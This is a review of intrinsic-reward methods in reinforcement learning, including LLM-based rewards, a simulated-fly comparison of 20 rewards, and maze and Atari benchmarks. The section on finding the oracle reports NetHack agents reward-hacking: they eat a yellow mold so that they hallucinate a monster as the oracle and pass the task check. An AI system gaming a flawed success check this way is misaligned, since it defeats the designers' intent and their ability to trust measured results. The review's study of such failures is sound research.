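A language model has already learned from text that keys open boxes, which the reward network needed many lifetimes to discover. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of knowledge into a reward for *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. On 10% to 20% of its screens, the game shows a short text message, such as "The door opens."

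The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which was better for the player. It could also choose neither. They then trained a small network to give each message a score r, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the language model prefers the higher-scoring message, and a difference of 2 to an 88% chance. The agent uses only the small network while it plays. The agent's intrinsic reward is r/Nᵖ if r is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise, where r is the message's score, N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, and p is a setting. With p = 1, opening a fourth door would earn a quarter as much as opening the first.

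Agents that learned from Motif's reward alone got higher game scores than agents that learned from the score alone, and agents with both rewards did better still. The score-trained agent hurried down through the dungeon, where it met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent with only Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. With both rewards, the agent used its better fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but died sooner than with Motif's reward alone.

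In tasks that rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, Motif made significant progress, while neither the task reward alone nor RND led to any success. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this partly to Motif's rewards coming early. Motif rewards the agent for opening a door, whereas a novelty bonus rewards it for seeing the new room, so the agent has to work out that opening the door led there. RND eventually did better than Motif on the easiest task, which was to reach the second level.

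### Finding the oracle by hallucinating

The hardest task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. Agents given both the task reward and Motif's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They waited thousands of steps for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate. They then approached another monster without attacking it. If they survived long enough, the hallucination eventually made that monster look like the oracle, and the program that checks the task recorded a success.

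Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that led to acceptable behaviour separately led to reward hacking together. There is little evidence that the task reward leads to acceptable behaviour by itself, since agents that learned from it alone made too little progress on this task to exploit it. The flaw was in the task reward, which was the same for a hallucinated oracle as for a real one, and Motif's reward taught the agent to survive long enough to exploit it.

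A policy-invariant reward would not have removed the problem, because if hallucinating is already one of the best ways to earn the task reward, it would still be one after the policy-invariant reward was added. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that success counted only while the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still did well but succeeded less often.

### Learning the reward while playing

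Motif needs a varied set of messages before training begins. The messages came from agents trained for a billion steps to raise the game score, so the method relied on a frequent task reward even when it was tested on tasks with a sparse one. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed the need to collect messages in advance in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Their system, ONI, sends messages from the agent's own games to a language model and updates the reward while the agent continues to play.

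The language model can't label messages as fast as the game produces them. Over 2 billion steps, it labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly one for every 2,500 steps. The researchers therefore compared three ways to use its labels. The simplest stores each labelled message as helpful or unhelpful and gives no reward for messages without a label. The second trains a network to predict the label, so it can also reward new messages. The third ranks pairs of messages, as Motif does.

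The second version matched Motif on every task except the oracle, and it consistently did slightly better than the version with stored labels. Ranking brought no clear gain, even though it can give a larger reward for a rare treasure than for a few coins. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents see too few kinds of message early in the game for this to matter. When they kept only 1% of the labels, the version with stored labels did much worse, but the one with a trained network did about as well as before.

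Without any task reward, the second version of ONI beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored). A system can therefore learn a useful reward of this kind without messages from score-trained agents, although Motif needs them.

### Suggested goals and scores

A language model can also suggest what to do next. In ELLM, which Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words and asks a language model for goals. It then compares a description of what the agent did with each suggested goal g:

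r_int = max over g of similarity(description, g), if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The similarity comes from a second language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. If the agent chops down a tree and one suggested goal was "chop tree", the similarity is high and the agent receives a reward. The program removes goals that the agent has already achieved in the episode, a step that Du and colleagues found essential.

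*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* argues that novelty alone is a poor guide in large environments, since an agent can endlessly find new ways to arrange furniture. In *Crafter*, a survival game where agents could attempt senseless actions such as eating a zombie, 64.9% of the goals suggested by the language model were sensible and achievable. Another 5% or so made sense but were impossible in the game, such as building a house. Agents rewarded for achieving the suggested goals tried more common-sense behaviours than agents with other intrinsic rewards, and usually did at least as well on later tasks.

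Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model's ratings as an intrinsic reward. At each step in DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a door, Llama 3.2 rated from 0 to 10 how much the objects in view would help the agent reach its goal. The agent received this rating and a novelty reward in addition to the task reward. They claim a significant improvement over novelty alone, but the individual runs don't clearly support it. With novelty alone, one of three agents reached average rewards of 0.6 to 0.7, one reached 0.2 to 0.4 and one learned nothing. With the ratings added, two reached 0.3 to 0.5 and one stayed below 0.2. The midpoints of these ranges average about 0.3 for both methods. The ratings may have made success more consistent, but three runs per method are too few to tell.

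### Reward functions written as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, returned to the optimal reward problem and used a language model to search for reward functions. Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of its environment, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains an agent with each one and measures the agent's success at the task. It then gives GPT-4 the best function and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and prompts it for 16 new versions. Each search runs for five rounds, and five separate searches produce up to 400 candidates per task.

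Eureka's rewards are specific to a task, so they are closer to hand-written shaping rewards than to curiosity. The search covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including walking robots, a drone and hands with five fingers. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83% of the tasks. That figure appears to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human result on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is 83%. After training in stages of increasing difficulty, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen rapidly, which no earlier system had done.

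One of the published examples shows that a reward can work without meaning what it appears to mean. For a hand that turns an object, GPT-4 added a part named "angular velocity penalty". When the object's speed is above 0.5, the code subtracts

0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. Eureka keeps whatever raises the task score, and its search doesn't separately test whether the code does what its name suggests.

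### How far these rewards carry human priorities

Klissarov and colleagues argue that a language model passes on some of what people care about, because it learned from human writing and human ratings of its answers. As evidence, they point to agents that play more like people, stay alive longer and are less likely to kill their pets. The researchers supplied some of these priorities in their standard prompt, which mentioned the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. But the reward also worked well with a prompt that gave no information about the game, so some priorities came from the language model.

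The prompt can also steer the agent. Compared with the prompt without hints, asking the language model to prefer gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, asking it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, and asking it to prefer going deeper led to 17% more descents. In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues used two opposite instructions, one to collect gold but not kill monsters and the other to kill monsters but not collect gold. ONI produced two clearly different agents, while a simplified version of ELLM, which compared messages with the goal word by word, produced nearly identical ones, presumably because the instructions contain almost the same words.

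On the standard tasks, however, the word-by-word version did about as well as Motif and ONI, so those tasks provide little evidence that the reward needs what a language model has learned about human preferences. The word-by-word method failed completely without a bonus for messages new to the episode, but novelty bonuses such as RND and NovelD did not improve on the task reward. Early in the game, a rough indication of which messages matter and an incentive not to repeat them may be enough.

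The language model also sometimes suggests bad goals. Of ELLM's suggested goals, 13.6% did not fit the situation and 16.4% went against common sense. Many of these do little harm because the agent gets no reward for a goal it can't achieve, but it gets as much reward for achieving a senseless goal as for achieving a useful one.

The wording of a prompt can change what the agent learns, even when the prompt expresses the right priorities. Klissarov and colleagues reworded Motif's prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. On the oracle task, agents with the original wording learned to hallucinate, while agents with the new wording learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the oracle. On the game-score task, the two prompts performed about equally well, so a designer who tested only the score would have missed the difference.

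## Controlled comparisons that change only the reward

In a fair comparison of rewards, the agents have the same environment, body, inputs, network for choosing actions, learning algorithm and amount of experience. Papers that introduce a new reward often compare it unfairly with published scores from agents that used other algorithms or trained for longer.

The experimenter also has to put the same effort into tuning each reward. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used bonus coefficients that ranged from 0.0005 for a reward for random actions to 0.05 for ICM, the prediction-error reward. Using one coefficient for both would have put at least one bonus far from its chosen size. But tuning one reward more than another can make it look better when it isn't. If four settings of one reward are equally good, and the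 scores of single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of four runs, one with each setting, will on average score about 10 points more than a single run with an equally good reward.

Some differences besides the reward are unavoidable. ICM needs extra prediction networks, DIAYN needs a discriminator and gives the policy a skill code as an additional input, and a count bonus needs none of these. The comparison is still useful if the policy network otherwise stays the same.

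### Twenty rewards in a simulated fly

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. They trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards and no task reward. Every agent had the same body, recurrent network and training settings, and 50 million decisions of experience. Seven of the rewards depended on novelty, prediction or learning progress, three on state entropy, and ten on control or skills.

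Ten times a second, the network picked one of seven movements: walk forward, turn left, turn right, turn hard left, turn hard right, stop or groom. Fixed controllers, built partly from recordings of real flies, then moved the fly's legs. The network trained in five-second episodes, in arenas with randomly placed obstacles and odour sources.

The test copied an experiment that Brezovec and colleagues published in 2023. Nine real flies, with their heads held still, walked in the dark on a ball floating on air while researchers recorded their brain activity. Kutscher and colleagues put each trained agent on a virtual ball, switched off its vision and smell, and stopped it from learning. They ran each agent nine times for 30 minutes, to match the nine flies, and counted a turn whenever the turning speed peaked above 200 degrees per second.

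Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction. The agents rewarded with RND, Proto-RL (an entropy reward) or one form of empowerment did not turn at all. The ICM agent turned right 14,997 times and never turned left. An agent that had learned from a task reward to walk to an odour source also turned only right, 10,541 times.

For the other agents, Kutscher and colleagues calculated a turning bias for each run, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns. A bias of 0 means equal numbers, and 2.3 means ten right turns for every left one. They also tested whether activity inside the network 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted its direction, because activity in one region of the real flies' brains does. In a second test, they tried to predict the direction from the fly's speed and turning in the same period. Accuracy in both tests is the average of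 the accuracies for left and right turns, so guessing scores 50%.

| Agent | Left turns | Right turns | Turning bias (mean ± standard deviation) | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 0.17 ± 1.90 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | −0.37 ± 2.27 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 76 | 121 | 0.38 ± 1.46 (six runs) | 65.4% | 66.3% |
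| APT | 252 | 534 | 0.79 ± 0.27 | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| CSF | 1,830 | 280 | −1.84 ± 1.03 | 52.7% | 59.0% |
| γ-Progress | 10,320 | 295 | −3.78 ± 0.96 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| C-TeC | 6,703 | 37 | −5.52 ± 0.93 | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| Untrained network with DIAYN's inputs | 195 | 189 | −0.05 ± 0.34 | 53.9% | 52.3% |

DIAYN came closest to the real flies' range of left and right turning biases. One fly turned left 140 times and right twice, another turned left 27 times and right 543 times, and DIAYN's runs varied about as much. The ratio between the two accuracies was also 0.91 for both DIAYN and the flies. However, the DIAYN agent made only about six turns a minute, compared with almost 15 for the flies.

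Kutscher and colleagues tested five untrained networks, an important control because a network with random weights also produces some turns. These networks' turns were evenly balanced, and their internal activity predicted turn direction with 50% to 56% accuracy, so the fly-like results did not come from the body or the network alone.

### How far the match with real flies goes

DIAYN had an advantage in the comparison of turning ranges. It kept one skill for a whole 30-minute run, so its nine runs showed nine different behaviours. Four other skill methods switched skills every 5 or 10 seconds. They used 180 or more skills in turn in each run, so any differences between left-turning and right-turning skills would have averaged out. The schedule can't explain the whole result, though, because the CSF agent and the untrained network with DIAYN's inputs followed the same schedule as DIAYN and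 varied much less.

The agents without skills were at a greater disadvantage because Kutscher and colleagues trained only one agent per reward. The nine runs of the ICM agent therefore came from a single policy, whereas the nine flies were separate animals. A second ICM agent with different starting weights might have turned only left. Training nine separate agents for each reward would have made the comparison with the nine flies fairer. The flies' range may also be partly an artefact, since Brezovec and colleagues attribute some of it to small asymmetries in how they mounted each fly on the ball.

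The prediction results have a similar weakness. The test pools the turns of all nine flies, and some flies turned mostly one way. Always guessing each fly's more common direction, using no information except which fly it is, would score 61.4% on the published turn counts, close to the 66.5% from brain activity. DIAYN's skills differ in their turning bias at least as much as the flies do, so recognising the skill could also account for much of DIAYN's score.

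DIAYN's result also depends little on what the network computes. Raw readings from the simulated fly's joints and body predicted its turns with 79.1% accuracy, only three percentage points below the network's internal activity. For Never Give Up, the raw readings reached 67.2%, which was higher than the network's activity. Kutscher and colleagues reported the best of seven sets of network activity for each agent, which slightly favours the agents over the flies.

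Kutscher and colleagues also compared the form of the activity. In the flies, the difference between activity in the left and right halves of the brain region rises with turning speed (a correlation of 0.19), and the sum rises with forward speed (0.43). In the DIAYN network, they searched for two patterns of activity that behave like the two halves, and found a pair with correlations of 0.15 and 0.41. This pair was the best of 45, but the same search in the untrained network reached only 0.02 and 0.11. This is better evidence that training with DIAYN made the network's activity more like the flies', although they did the search in detail for only one trained agent.

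Using identical settings may also have put some rewards at a disadvantage. The networks that calculate the rewards received only about 245 updates during training, one for every 204,800 decisions, and most updates used 256 of those decisions. RND's bonus is supposed to fade as its predictor learns familiar observations, but with so few updates it may hardly have faded. Several rewards also differed from their original versions. For example, CSF did not use its special way of estimating future reward, and RND's return stopped at the end of each episode. The ranking therefore applies to these 20 implementations under one set of conditions, and RND's failure to turn is weak evidence about how RND would behave with a well-trained predictor.

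The seven fixed movements limited what an agent could learn from any of the rewards. No agent could develop a new way of walking, and left and right turns were separate choices, so even a slight preference for one produced a turning bias. The fixed movements probably also helped DIAYN, which can make its skills recognisable through small differences in pose on robots with free joints. The simulated fly had no direct control of its pose, so DIAYN could make skills distinct mainly by choosing different mixtures of walking, turning and grooming.

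Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy while the population covers many. DIAYN's objective is consistent with this idea, but the experiment did not test how the flies came to differ.

### Zebrafish with four rewards

The fly study extends earlier work by the same group on larval zebrafish. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Keller, Kirsch and colleagues (2025) gave virtual fish one of four intrinsic rewards calculated from a world model. One was ICM, in the −log p form that Burda and colleagues used. The virtual environments simulated free swimming and an experiment in which researchers held a real fish's head still.

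The agents learned a world model but used it only to calculate the reward, never to plan. If they had also planned with it, a reward that led to better training data would have improved both the model and the plans, and the experimenter could not have told how much of the change in behaviour came from the reward itself.

The zebrafish study compared only two broad kinds of behaviour, active and passive. It therefore offers fewer ways to tell rewards apart than the fly study, where two agents could be equally active but have very different turning patterns.

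### Four rewards in the same mazes

Kayal and colleagues tested which kind of bonus helps an agent find a sparse task reward in MiniGrid, the family of small grid worlds that includes DoorKey. All the agents used the same policy gradient algorithm and the same network for choosing actions. One had no bonus, and each of the others had a count bonus, ICM, a reward for the entropy of the policy's actions, or DIAYN. Each agent trained for 40 million frames, with five runs per condition.

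Kayal and colleagues trained DIAYN on a different schedule because its reward conflicted with the task reward when they added the two together. They trained the skills alone for 25 million frames, then trained the resulting network on the task for 15 million. The other agents could learn from the task reward for all 40 million frames.

With grid input, the agent received codes for the type, colour and state of the contents of the 49 squares in front of it. The count bonus performed best in all four environments, with ICM close behind. In the large version of DoorKey, agents with no bonus, the entropy bonus or DIAYN struggled. *Minding Motivation* also found that a count bonus worked best on this map.

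The table shows the average number of frames before an agent first received the task reward in two of the environments, and before it received the reward for the third time in DoorKey.

| Bonus | DoorKey, first reward | DoorKey, third reward | FourRooms, first reward (grid input) | FourRooms, first reward (image input) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Count | 496,000 | 783,000 | 15,500 | 7,600 |
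| Action entropy | 595,000 | 3,301,000 | 2,479,000 | 7,700 |
| ICM | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 | 89,000 | 7,500 |
| DIAYN, during skill training | Never | Never | 2,100 | 3,277,000 |
| DIAYN, during task training | 2,087,000 | 2,517,000 | 29,000 | 4,500 |

In DoorKey, the agent with the entropy bonus first reached the goal sooner than the ICM agent but took almost twice as long to reach it three times. Rewarding random actions can lead to a lucky success, but it also keeps the agent from repeating that success. The averages don't show how much the runs differed. In FourRooms with grid input, one run out of five accounts for almost all of the entropy bonus's average of 2,479,000.

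DIAYN found the goal in FourRooms fastest during skill training but never found it in DoorKey. Skills that spread out over a maze will soon include one that passes the goal, but nothing in DIAYN's reward favours picking up a key and then using it on a door. During task training, the DIAYN agents covered more positions than any others in three of the four environments and still had the lowest average task return, so coverage was a poor guide to success in these mazes. Heat maps showed that DIAYN agents often stayed in corners and other places that are easy to recognise.

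### The same mazes as images

Kayal and colleagues then replaced the codes with a 56-by-56-pixel picture of the same 49 squares. The count bonus lost its lead and did poorly in most environments. ICM also did poorly everywhere except in the empty room. The entropy bonus produced slightly higher returns than the others in DoorKey and FourRooms, probably because it depends only on the policy's action probabilities and does not require measuring which images are similar.

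To count images, the program turned each one into a list of features, combined the features in 16 random ways, and recorded whether each result was positive or negative. Images with the same 16-sign code shared one count. There are at most 65,536 codes for 40 million frames, and nothing ensures that images with the same code are alike in ways that matter for the task. For example, an open door and a closed door could share a count, and two views of the same wall could be counted separately.

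Kayal and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of learning good features from images. Their tables suggest that finding the goal was not the main problem. In the three environments that were the same size for both inputs, agents with the count bonus and image input received the task reward three times within the first 80,000 frames on average, or 0.2% of their training. In FourRooms, they found the reward sooner than agents with grid input. In most environments, they then failed to learn a reliable policy from these early successes, and their actions stayed highly random throughout training.

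Changing the input tested more than the bonus, because the network that chooses actions also had to learn from images. Kayal and colleagues reused the bonus coefficients they had selected for grid input, so the ranking for images may partly reflect poor tuning. DoorKey results can't be compared directly between the two inputs, because the map was 16 by 16 squares for grid input and 8 by 8 for images.

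### Robots that learn to follow commands

Curiosity can also affect how well an agent learns a task with many goals. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained simulated robots, each with two wheels, an arm, a low-resolution camera and touch sensors, to follow commands such as "push red cube". Each command combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five objects, giving 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of them and were tested on the other 120, which combined familiar words in new ways.

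The robot earned a task reward for carrying out the command and two intrinsic rewards:

r_total = r_task + η · KL(q ‖ p) + α · H(π)

The first intrinsic reward is for curiosity. The robot's world model has a probability distribution p over a hidden summary of the robot's situation, and each observation changes p to a new distribution q. The reward is large when this change is large. For example, if the summary were a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and an observation moved its average from 0 to 1, the KL divergence between p and q would be 0.5 nats. The second intrinsic reward is for the entropy of the robot's movements, H(π), which favours trying varied actions.

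VIME rewards an agent only for changes in its beliefs about how the world works, while this reward also counts what the agent learns about where things are. A robot that already understood how objects move could still earn reward by turning to see what was behind it.

Tinker and colleagues compared three levels of curiosity, with ten robots at each. The first group had no curiosity reward, the second had one for vision, touch and arm position, and the third also had one for a tutor's voice. The voice named whatever goal the robot had just achieved, even if it was not the commanded one. Curiosity about the voice rewards the robot for achieving goals whose names it can't yet predict, which probably helps it connect words with actions.

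After 60,000 training episodes, the robots with full curiosity succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had not practised, compared with 41% for those without curiosity. After 120,000 episodes, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training needed but did little to raise the success rate the robots could eventually reach. Partway through training, the robots with full curiosity often seemed to play with objects without carrying out the command.

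All three groups were rewarded for varied movements, so the difference between 41% and 85.1% measures what curiosity added to that reward. Because every group had the movement reward, the experiment can't show what that reward contributed or whether curiosity would work as well alone. Tinker and colleagues report that combining the two rewards was crucial for exploration in their earlier maze experiments, but that was a different task.

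They also trained a more conventional agent with the movement bonus and a recurrent network but no world model. When trained on all six verbs, it succeeded on almost none of the commands. When trained on only the three easiest-looking verbs ("watch", "be near" and "push forward"), it succeeded on about 59%. This agent lacked both the curiosity reward and the world model, so its failure isn't evidence that curiosity helps. The robots without curiosity are the better comparison. They had the same two rewards as the conventional agent and did far better.

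The range of commands mattered about as much as the reward. Robots with full curiosity but only 48 possible commands succeeded 29% of the time on commands they had not practised. They trained on 16 commands instead of 60, so they saw fewer examples of how verbs, colours and objects combine.

### Tests on later tasks

A reward can seem to work well during exploration but teach the agent nothing useful. The Unsupervised RL Benchmark, which Laskin, Yarats and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early attempt to test this under common conditions. According to Kayal and colleagues, agents first train on simulated robots without a task reward, and the benchmark then measures how quickly they adapt to a range of tasks. It covered eight methods, including ICM, RND, APT and DIAYN.

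The skill methods generally adapted less well than those that rewarded novelty or prediction error, but this weakness is not inherent to learning skills. Contrastive Intrinsic Control (Laskin and colleagues, 2022) learns skills by contrastive training but rewards the agent for the entropy of the features it visits, and it did better on the same benchmark than the earlier methods. METRA, which rewards distance, was a later attempt to solve the same problem.

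The value of pretraining also depends on the task that follows. Pretraining with DIAYN gave Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated robots a head start, but in MiniGrid the network pretrained with DIAYN did worse than an untrained one. A robot may already learn to run while making its skills distinct, and Eysenbach and colleagues started from the best skill for each task. A skill that stays in a recognisable corner of a maze is a poor starting point for an agent that has to fetch a key.

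### Comparisons with human players

Human play is another standard for judging intrinsic rewards, since people explore games without being told how. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) used recordings of agents in three Atari games and Minecraft. They calculated how much the recorded behaviour would have earned for input entropy, information gain and empowerment, rather than training a new agent for each reward. All three correlated more strongly with similarity to human players than with the task reward.

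Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared adults, children and agents in *Crafter*, the survival game that ELLM also used. Entropy and empowerment were consistently higher for people who made more progress, but information gain was not. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that variety may matter more early in exploration and control more later.

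Both studies compare rewards on the same behaviour, so differences in training don't affect the comparison. But neither result shows that people seek what these formulas measure. Making a pickaxe lets a player do more things, so empowerment would rise with progress even if the player only wanted to win. To show that a reward leads to human-like play, researchers would have to train agents on it and compare what they do.

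### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The results are most consistent for small mazes with simple inputs, where count bonuses did well in both *Minding Motivation* and the experiments by Kayal and colleagues, who used a similar network and learning algorithm. There is also some agreement that making skills distinguishable is a poor way to find a single distant goal. DIAYN failed to reach the goal in DoorKey during skill training, and it explored little in Park and colleagues' image-based robot environments.

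DIAYN ranked low at finding a goal in the mazes but high at behaving like a group of flies. Its skills were a handicap in the mazes because only one route earned a reward, whereas the fly study measured the variety between skills. CSF, by contrast, explored about as well as METRA on simulated robots, but its simulated flies mostly turned left. C-TeC covered more ground than ICM, RND and APT in its own paper, yet more than 99% of its turns in the fly study were to the left. A fly that always circles one way could still collect a high intrinsic reward, so these results don't show that the agents failed to learn from their rewards.

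On Atari games, much of the apparent advantage of a bonus disappears when the comparison includes enough games. Kayal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Taiga and colleagues, which compared pseudo-counts, RND, ICM and a method that adds noise to the network, and found that none of them outperformed the ε-greedy rule. Chen and colleagues similarly estimated that RND was about as likely to lose as to win against the same algorithm without a bonus. RND does score highly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but that game has unusually sparse rewards.

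Whether a lifetime bonus, which carries over between episodes, works better than an episodic one, which resets each episode, depends on the environment. Wang and colleagues found that episodic bonuses mattered more in MiniGrid, where every episode has a new map. Henaff and colleagues later compared the two in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on *NetHack*. They found that episodic bonuses tended to work better when episodes had little in common, and lifetime bonuses when episodes shared more structure.

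## Controlled comparisons that change the network

When a paper introduces a new reward and a larger network together, an experimenter needs four groups of agents to tell which one raised the score: small networks with and without the new reward, and large networks with and without it.

| | No bonus | Bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Large network | 40 | 42 | 2 |
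| Effect of the larger network | 30 | 22 | |

The bonus adds 6 points on average and the larger network adds 26. A paper that compared only small networks without the bonus to large networks with it would report a gain of 32 points, and might credit the whole gain to the bonus.

The bonus adds 10 points in one network and 2 in the other, so the average of 6 describes neither well. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the other. Sorg and colleagues found a real example in worm-hunting agents, where an extra reward helped agents that could plan a few steps ahead but not agents that could plan eight.

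An interaction can arise merely because scores have an upper limit. If the highest possible score is 45, the bonus can add at most 5 points with the large network. Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. Suppose the scores of single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and each group has five runs. The standard error is then about 4.5 points for each average effect, but 8.9 for the difference between the bonus's effects in the two networks. Only the network's 26-point effect would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many runs.

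### Several bonuses with one learning algorithm

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared bonuses while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. Every agent trained for 200 million frames with Rainbow, which estimates the return of each action and combines several improvements to DQN, an earlier Atari agent. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, newer bonuses did little or no better than older ones. On five of six other games with difficult exploration, agents with a bonus did about as well as agents using only the ε-greedy rule. On easier games, a bonus usually hurt performance.

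Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, extended the comparison to 60 games. These are some of the average scores, with *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* as examples of games that need little exploration:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
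| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| *Asterix* | 17,337 | 14,856 | 18,773 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| *Space Invaders* | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

The method in the last column changes the network instead of the reward. Noisy networks add noise to their weights and learn how much to add, so the agent tries varied actions without any bonus. This was the only method that clearly improved on ε-greedy across the 60 games, although it did worse than pseudo-counts and RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

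The researchers had tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which could have made them too strong for other games. They therefore retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five easier games, but the bonuses still helped on only a few games. Training for 1 billion frames did not help on the difficult games, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Burda and colleagues' original RND results make it possible to compare the same bonus with two learning algorithms:

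| Game | Burda and colleagues' algorithm, without and with RND | Rainbow, without and with RND |
|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 → 8,152 | 780 → 5,199 |
| *Venture* | 0 → 1,859 | 1,592 → 1,555 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 → 8,666 | 26,039 → 19,422 |

On *Venture*, adding RND raised PPO's score from zero to a good one but barely changed Rainbow's. The comparison is rough because Burda and colleagues trained their PPO agents for almost ten times as many frames and used extra techniques, such as counting intrinsic reward past the end of a game, that the Rainbow agents lacked.

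Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that a bonus might add little to Rainbow because the algorithm stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often. An agent that finds a rare reward by luck can learn from that one event many times, so it has less need of a bonus to bring it back to the same place.

### How much credit goes to architecture

The 2021 paper's abstract suggests that recent gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* "may be better attributed to architecture change" than to better exploration. The conclusion is more cautious and also mentions longer training and other techniques as possible causes.

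Some evidence supports this view. With Rainbow, each bonus scored higher after 200 million frames than in the paper that introduced it, and RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. Rainbow with ε-greedy also often does well on games that once seemed to need special exploration methods because DQN with ε-greedy failed on them.

The researchers never varied the architecture, so they inferred its effect from comparisons with older papers. They also use the word "architecture" broadly. According to the 2019 paper, the agents used the standard Atari network from 2015. Rainbow's main improvements are that it learns from several steps of reward at a time, replays important experience more often, and predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average. Only the last of these changes the network, and it mainly affects the output layer. The results are therefore better evidence about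 learning algorithms than about the form or size of a network.

The suggestion also applies only to the progress from older bonuses to newer ones. Rainbow without a bonus scored 780 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the rise to about 5,000 depended on having one. Running every bonus with both DQN and Rainbow would show how much the bonus and the underlying agent each contributed.

### Lighter networks in small mazes

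Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022) varied the network in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*. They used the same learning algorithm throughout and trained agents in MiniGrid with a count bonus, RND or RIDE, which rewards an agent for changing its surroundings.

The standard agent had one network with two outputs, the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. Its first three layers were convolutional, so they applied the same small filters across the whole view. The light version used two separate networks without convolutional layers. RND and RIDE also need networks to calculate their rewards, and the researchers tested light versions of those too.

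The table shows how many million frames agents took to reach the best possible average return, over three runs. A ">" means they did not reach it within that many frames.

| Reward and networks | 7 small rooms | 10 small rooms | 7 large rooms | Key corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, standard | 0.93 | 1.87 | >30 | >30 |
| Count, light policy | 1.64 | 2.52 | >30 | >30 |
| RND, standard | 3.86 | 7.84 | >30 | 10.84 |
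| RND, light reward networks | 5.66 | 6.68 | >30 | 10.97 |
| RND, all light | >20 | >20 | >30 | >30 |
| RIDE, standard | 2.49 | 2.27 | 4.01 | 6.63 |
| RIDE, light reward networks | 1.63 | 1.75 | >30 | 9.44 |
| RIDE, all light | 1.42 | >20 | >30 | 8.00 |

The choice of network changes which reward looks best. In the seven small rooms, the count bonus was fastest with standard networks, but RIDE was fastest with light ones. RND still worked with light reward networks in three of the four mazes but failed everywhere when the policy network was also light. On a fifth, harder map, only RIDE with standard networks succeeded, after about 31 million frames.

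Size explains little of this, because the light policy networks had only 7% fewer parameters than the standard one (27,784 compared with 29,896). They differed more in the type of layer and in whether the two outputs shared a network, and Andres and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. The networks that calculate the rewards shrank by about 30%, but their layers also changed.

With only three runs, one failed run can determine an entry in the table. With light reward networks, for example, two of RIDE's three runs learned the task with seven large rooms, but the average never reached the target. An experiment with more runs might find a much smaller difference.

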